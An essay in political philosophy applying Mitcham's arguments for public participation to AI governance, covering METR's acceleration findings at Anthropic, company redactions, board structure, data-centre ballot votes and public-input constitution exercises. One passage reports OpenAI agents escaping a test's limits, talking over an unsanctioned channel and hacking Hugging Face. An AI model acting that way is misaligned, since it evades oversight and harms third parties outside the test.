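In *Midstream Modulation of Technology* (2006), Erik Fisher, Roop Mahajan and Mitcham considered how technology could be guided from within the laboratory. Governments usually try to control technology upstream, by deciding what research to fund, or downstream, by regulating products. Midstream modulation means adjusting research and engineering for social reasons while the work is under way. For example, a chemist who can use either of two solvents might consider which is safer to throw away. This partly solves the problem with Winner's demand for early representation, because researchers can keep adjusting their work as they learn whom a technology will affect.

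Midstream modulation qualifies the 1997 case for public participation, because scientists and engineers make the adjustments, ideally together with others, and lay people don't have to take part. It could lead to better outcomes, but it does nothing for moral autonomy, since people who live with the product still live with other people's choices, even if those choices are more considerate. Researchers also can't change much from inside a laboratory. They can replace a solvent, but they are unlikely to conclude that the product should not exist, and their employer is unlikely to welcome that conclusion if they do.

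Mitcham returned to the question of who should decide in a 2007 article with the philosopher Adam Briggle in Revista CTS, an Ibero-American journal on science, technology and society. They mainly criticize the bargain proposed in 1945 by Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had directed American wartime research. Scientists would receive public money and choose their own research, and society would eventually benefit. Mitcham and Briggle call this a paradox because Bush justifies research that aims at no social benefit by the social benefits it produces.

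Mitcham and Briggle test the bargain with a thought experiment from the political philosopher John Rawls, in which you choose the rules of a society without knowing what position you will have in it. Very few people are scientists, so you probably won't be one. Would you still agree to pay scientists to study whatever they like? This effectively shows that the bargain favours the people who proposed it, but it doesn't refute the bargain. A non-scientist might agree if free research cured more diseases than directed research. Mitcham and Briggle doubt that it reliably does, and say that only faith could support the belief that all spending on science benefits society.

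They also compare research budgets. At the time, the United States spent about half of its non-military research money on biomedicine, while Japan and Germany spent 4 percent. Japan spent 20 percent on energy and the United States 3 percent. Yet life in these countries was similarly comfortable. These differences suggest that science doesn't determine what a country should study, which supports Mitcham's 1997 argument that expertise cannot supply the missing values.

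Mitcham and Briggle are cautious about concluding from this that the public should participate. Ten years after the essay on participation, they present deliberation by citizens, usually on a small scale, as just one of five ways of setting the research agenda. Scientists can also set it themselves, or companies can follow consumer demand. Interest groups can compete for influence, mainly through elected representatives. Or an elite of non-scientists can take charge, like the philosopher-kings in Plato's *Republic*. Mitcham and Briggle complain that leaving the agenda to scientists or markets means attending to how much research there is and neglecting its direction, but they do not conclude that citizens should set it instead. Every society uses a mixture, they say, and perhaps the best option is whichever one favours precaution and moderation.

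In 2009 Mitcham called for a "policy turn" in engineering ethics. Traditional engineering ethics is mostly about individual conduct, such as whether an engineer should report a faulty bridge. A policy turn adds the question of who decided to build the bridge and why. This is compatible with the 1997 essay and addresses the same readers, but it asks engineers to become more political. They could do that without sharing their decisions with the public, and those who are good at politics might even find it easier to get their way.

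### Sovereignty and Leo Strauss

In *Political Philosophy of Technology*, Mitcham (2022) looks beyond decisions about particular technologies to the relationship between technology and the state. He takes the concept of sovereignty from Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century French thinker who defined the state by its supreme power rather than, as Aristotle had, by how well people live in it. Mitcham hypothesizes that state sovereignty and the power of modern technology developed together. A government needs surveys, roads and communications to rule a large territory, and engineering benefited from states that protected free inquiry and left inventors alone. He concludes that there is "no modern technology without the nation-state" and that the nation-state also requires technology.

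Mitcham doesn't discuss lay participation in this essay, so its bearing on the 1997 case must be inferred. The essay seems to weaken the argument for democratic elites. That argument assumes that the government supervises technology independently, but if Mitcham is right, governments get much of their power from the technologies they are supposed to supervise. American nuclear power is a good example, since the government that regulated the industry had also set out to create it.

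The essay also raises a problem for participation. Mitcham quotes the political philosopher Leo Strauss, who held that the classical thinkers wanted "strict moral-political supervision of inventions", with a good and wise city deciding which inventions to use and which to suppress. But they had to make an exception for weapons, because a city that refused them might lose a war to one that didn't, so good cities had to follow the practice of bad ones. A city that decides by thick participation has the same problem. Its citizens could deliberate at length and reject a weapon by a large majority, but still have to build it because their neighbours did.

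Strauss's wise city sounds more like rule by an elite than like a public hearing. But Mitcham does not fully side with Strauss. He ends by suggesting that Bernard Stiegler's politics may be better suited to the present dangers. Stiegler, a French philosopher, tried to raise public awareness and start new ways of living with technology.

Glen Miller's reply, *Toward a More Expansive Political Philosophy of Technology* (2022), is closer in spirit to Mitcham's 1997 argument. Miller argues that technology has weakened the ties between neighbours and created many publics that form around particular problems, often across borders. A single sovereign authority can no longer speak for all of them, so it should act rarely and prudently, while others make decisions as locally as possible or in new forms that don't depend on geography. This would suit a waste site better than climate change, where one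 region's decision affects everyone. Miller recognises that many problems are now global, but doesn't explain who would settle a conflict between two of these publics.

Mitcham has since argued more directly for politics over ethics. In *Political Philosophy of Engineering and Technology*, a 2024 c:o/re workshop statement, he hypothesizes that ethics is increasingly inadequate for thinking critically about engineering, and asks political philosophers to pay more attention to technology in the rivalry between great powers. In an article from the same year, he cites Aristotle's remark that moral arguments are not enough to make most people good.

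Sand (2026), in *Where to Political Philosophy of Technology?*, objects to this use of Aristotle. If people ignore moral arguments, that might be a reason for laws and punishments, but this reasoning assumes that lawmakers know what is right. Lawmakers may be just as likely to ignore moral arguments as everyone else. More importantly, people who don't comply may have good reasons to disagree. Sand follows the philosopher Charles Larmore in distinguishing a reason to do something from a reason to make others do it. Someone may have excellent reasons to give up meat without having any right to force their neighbours to. For Sand, political philosophy should start from reasonable disagreement about urgent matters.

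This is a good criticism of the later Mitcham, and the earlier Mitcham could have made it, since his fifth argument for participation was respect for people's own judgment and his eighth was the lack of a moral consensus. But Sand does not say who should decide when reasonable people disagree, and urgency tends to favour officials. Berger took three years to hear everyone and write his report, and Canada could wait that long because the gas would still be there.

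## What the arguments imply for governing AI

Mitcham published his essay in 1997, before Google, OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so the implications for AI drawn here are inferences from his arguments rather than his own conclusions. His arguments still apply fairly well. A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, called frontier models, and decide how to test them and when to release them. Governments have begun to check this work, mostly by hiring their own specialists, but almost everyone else learns of these decisions only after they are made.

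AI is also harder to govern than a pipeline because companies keep much of the evidence secret, the technology changes within months, and the people it affects live in nearly every country.

### Whose interests do the experts serve?

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses AI to help build new ones. If this speeds up research enough, new models could arrive faster than anyone can check them. In 2026 the company gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data so it could measure this effect. White (2026) summarises the findings in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter from the company to a committee of the British House of Commons. METR found that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.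 METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI use accounts for most of the acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it did so because the evidence was "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

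This is a respectable reason, because if faster AI research is dangerous, so is publishing instructions for it. But the same information is worth a great deal of money to Anthropic's competitors, and White also cites commercial sensitivity. An outsider can't tell which reason mattered more without reading what the company removed.

Elected representatives have not seen the full report either. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked for it, but White refused on 4 December, while accepting that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), in a reply under the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne seems to be right, since the danger of publishing a document is not a reason to withhold it from legislators who promise not to publish it, unless the company expects them to leak it. The refusal matters for the case for democratic elites, which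 depends on representatives being able to find out what they need to know.

The outside experts seem willing to disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. But METR's independence has limits. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic could have vetoed it. They add that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

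All this strengthens Mitcham's argument that experts promote their own interests, though mainly as an argument for giving rival experts and legislators access to the evidence. It gives at least as much support to his argument that experts cannot escape influence. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so somebody has to decide how strong the signs must be before a company treats a threshold as crossed. Toxicologists face a similar choice, but they don't usually work for a company that is racing to sell the chemical they are assessing.

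Government experts can have divided interests as well. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, objected that Matt Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI, was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. She called this a clear conflict of interest. Her complaint is not evidence that Clifford did anything improper, but people who must rely on experts reasonably care whether those experts hold conflicting roles.

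Anthropic's answer to the problem of self-interest is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees. Lichtenberg (2026) explains how it works in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trust holds a single share that carries no right to profits but elects a majority of the company's board. Four of its five seats are filled, by the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The seven founders control another share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. Public stockholders have the remaining 49.9 percent, so they can hardly ever decide anything. The exception is when most of the founders cannot agree, in which case the founders' share follows the public stockholders' votes.

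Trustees who don't profit from their share are probably better guardians of the public interest than investors would be. But voters did not choose them and cannot remove them, so they are not democratic elites. They are closer to the philosopher-kings on Mitcham and Briggle's list. They may also lack final authority, since Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock market filing, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

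Mowshowitz also reads the filing as describing a business that depends on AI systems improving themselves and expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic therefore has a large financial interest in the process that METR was measuring. However, according to White, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to "pace the frontier" and for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself, which a purely selfish company would be unlikely to request. A parliamentary question by the MP David Reed, in Reed and Elmore (2026), *USA*, also refers to a decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next frontier model. Restraint of this kind resembles midstream modulation and has the same weakness, because the people inside the company who choose it can also abandon it.

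### Can the public stop a technology?

American voters have little influence over what a frontier model does, but in 2026 many of them could vote on data centres. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, counted 47 ballot measures up to 13 November, and the results of 46 of them limited data centres.

Most of these votes took place on 3 November, when voters backed limits in 40 of 41 local contests. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*, reports that voters passed five complete bans (one in California, one in Florida and three in Ohio) and twelve partial bans, eight of them in Ohio. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require a review of certain developments, including data centres.

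The city council of Clarksville, Arkansas, approved two ordinances in July to finance data centre projects, one with up to $50 billion in bonds. Residents then collected 425 signatures against each ordinance, enough to force referendums, set for 1 December. These were formally about the bonds, not about whether anyone could build. Hollis, Maine, scheduled a vote on a moratorium for a week later.

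These cases strongly support Mitcham's claim that nothing gets done without public participation, at least as a prediction about towns with referendums. The Clarksville council might have avoided some trouble by consulting residents before July. But the figure of 46 out of 47 doesn't measure what Americans in general think of data centres, because towns where nobody objects have no reason to hold a vote. The 425 people with a petition may not be typical even of Clarksville.

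The votes are even weaker evidence about AI itself, because somebody who votes against a data centre over her electricity bill may still use a chatbot every day. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure among the voters' concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises utility bills and pollution, and adds that Black environmental organisers had waged this fight for years.

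Data centre votes, like the consultation about Martin's freeway, leave out the larger question, although these residents get a real decision. A town can keep a data centre out, but the company can build it in another town, and the model will then be available in both. The company could also go where opposition is weakest, which may be a poor place whose residents have less time for petitions. So the argument that affected people should have a say is convincing for noise, water and electricity, where the effects fall on a definite group. It doesn't give a town a special claim to decide how fast AI should develop, and a local referendum would be a poor way to decide that.

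Enough local refusals could still slow the whole industry, because AI models run on computers that have to be housed somewhere. Dozens of votes on other questions would then have produced a national AI policy. People who want AI to slow down might welcome that result, but they could not easily call it thick participation, since nobody would have deliberated about whether to slow AI down.

### Can lay people judge usefully?

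AI companies have sometimes asked the public directly how a model should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative of the country in age, gender, income and region. The exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

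Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a written list of principles that it uses to train a model. It then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on one written by its own staff. The two documents overlapped by about half, and the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. The models performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less social bias. Anthropic later added only one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

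OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tried something similar in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank alternative answers that a model might give, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings mostly agreed with the document. Where they differed, OpenAI made some of the changes the participants seemed to want and declined others.

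The Anthropic exercise gives a little support to Mitcham's argument that public participation leads to better outcomes. Lay people who did not know how to train a model wrote principles that worked about as well as the company's, and somewhat better on bias. However, Anthropic designed the exercise, edited the statements and chose the tests. A bias test also cannot show whether a principle is good, and there is no neutral test that could.

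The exercises do less to address the argument that no expert can supply the missing values. Anthropic left out statements that divided the participants, which is sensible if the aim is a constitution that most people can accept. But Mitcham's argument was about the disagreements, which this method leaves for the company to settle. If half the participants want a chatbot to refuse to discuss methods of suicide with anyone, and half want it to answer a nurse, the company still has to decide what the model does when a nurse asks.

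Neither exercise strongly supports the idea that people learn by participating. Voting on statements and ranking answers take less effort than a deliberative poll. Coming up with a rule for chatbots might make someone think harder about them, but it wouldn't teach them much about how companies test a model for dangerous abilities.

The larger problem is that neither exercise let the participants decide whether to build the model, when to release it or what to do if it caused harm. This is typical, according to *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on AI in public spaces. Its review of earlier research finds that many participatory projects are brief, begin after the objectives are set, and rarely give people rights once a system is in use, such as the right to contest it or have it audited. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), on AI in the public sector, cites earlier work in which adding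 stakeholders did not change the structural conditions of decision making. It adds that even enforceable requirements for participation can become one more thing for an institution to document.

This criticism is mostly fair, but it goes too far if it implies that consultation is worthless. A disability principle in a widely used model may affect more people than the Berger inquiry did. But Anthropic both organised the exercise and decided how much of the input to use, and it was free to adopt one principle or none. In the terms of the 1997 debate, that makes the exercise a hearing.

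### Who is affected, and who can represent them?

It is even harder to identify everyone affected by a frontier model than everyone affected by a pipeline. The model affects its users, workers whose employers buy it, and people who have never heard of it. Onwurah's letter describes an incident in July 2026 in which several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test. They communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts other people's models and data. Hugging Face and its users had no say in how OpenAI ran the test.

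The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2025) argues in *Artificial intelligence, the common good, and the democratic deficit in AI governance* that the public has been left out at an earlier stage. He notes that nearly everyone agrees that AI should serve the common good. People also agree on general values such as fairness and security, but they disagree about what these require, which community counts, and how much weight future generations should get. Governments and companies go straight from the vague values to specific laws and products, skipping the public argument that should come in between, which Coeckelbergh calls a technocratic shortcut.

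One of Coeckelbergh's examples is the European Union's AI Act. In December 2023 a small number of representatives settled crucial parts of it in closed negotiations between the European Parliament and the member states' governments, and citizens had no opportunity to contest the result. The example is weaker than it looks because the negotiators came from an elected parliament and from governments that answer to voters, so a supporter of democratic elites would say that the system worked. Coeckelbergh's objection therefore depends on his further claim that elections are not enough, and he recommends citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls alongside parliaments. His complaint is more convincing about chatbots, where unelected company executives and boards decide what the common good means.

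Coeckelbergh also wants citizens to contribute to the common good by deliberating and by using AI creatively. This resembles the duty to take part that follows from Mitcham and von Schomberg's idea of shared responsibility. He is less helpful on borders. He says that the common good exists at every level from the local community to humanity, and that the levels need not exclude one another. He accepts that there will be trade-offs between them but leaves these to further discussion, and it is unclear who would represent humanity in that discussion.

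Governments try to represent their citizens in decisions about AI, with mixed success. Answering Reed, the minister Chris Elmore said that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, continues to test the world's most capable models before their release. Yet *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute. The British public had representatives with access to experts, but regulators are in a weak position when a company, in this case an American one, can decline an inspection.

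The case for leaving the safety of frontier models to specialists is nonetheless stronger than it was for pipelines. Dangerous abilities are difficult to measure, even for full-time specialists. METR had extensive internal data, but its researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain about how to interpret it. A citizens' panel with an information pack would be unlikely to do better. Some of the details may also be dangerous to publish, which makes an open hearing awkward. An inquiry as long as Berger's would end after the models under review were obsolete.

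Mistakes with AI may also do much more harm. López Cerezo's right to make our own mistakes does not cover such cases, because if one country's voters approved a system that caused a catastrophe, most of the victims might live elsewhere. This considerably weakens the argument from moral autonomy. The case for a company's right to take the same risk is weaker still, since fewer people would have approved the company's decision.

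John Tasioulas, a philosopher who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, argues in *To the shoemakers and the ship-builders* that talk of safety and existential risk has limited democratic control of AI, because it favours discussion among experts and pushes ordinary people's experience aside. He also thinks people value participation partly because it affirms their status as free and equal citizens, whatever it does for the quality of decisions. To show that process can matter as well as results, he compares cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. A patient mainly wants an accurate diagnosis and may not care whether a machine makes it, but a defendant could reasonably object to a robot judge even if its sentences were more consistent than a human's.

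Tasioulas is right that the word "safety" can make a political choice sound technical, but some of the questions involved are still technical. Specialists should assess whether a model can help someone break into a power grid. How much of that risk to accept in return for better medicine is more of a political choice. The same division applies to the Hugging Face incident. Engineers have to work out how the agents escaped, but legislators and the public can decide whether companies must report such incidents, an issue Onwurah raised with the government.

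This is a version of the division of labour that Renn and Brooks proposed, and it is the strongest application to AI of Mitcham's argument about missing values. The argument that affected people should have a say remains strong as a moral claim, but it no longer helps much in deciding whom to invite. One vote among several billion would give nobody much control over their own life. Tasioulas's reason, equal status, would still apply to such a vote, but nobody has a way to hold one.

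Even a well-informed national public would have to consider what other countries were doing. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic is unwilling to slow down alone and wants the whole industry to slow down together. A country could take the same position for the same reason, as Strauss's good city did about weapons. Elmore says that the British prime minister has called for an international agreement around four "guardrails" for AI, and that the government will put AI safety at the top of the agenda when it chairs the G20 group of large economies. Such an agreement would make it easier for any one public to choose caution. But governments would negotiate it and specialists would draft the technical standards, so most citizens would take part only by voting in national elections.
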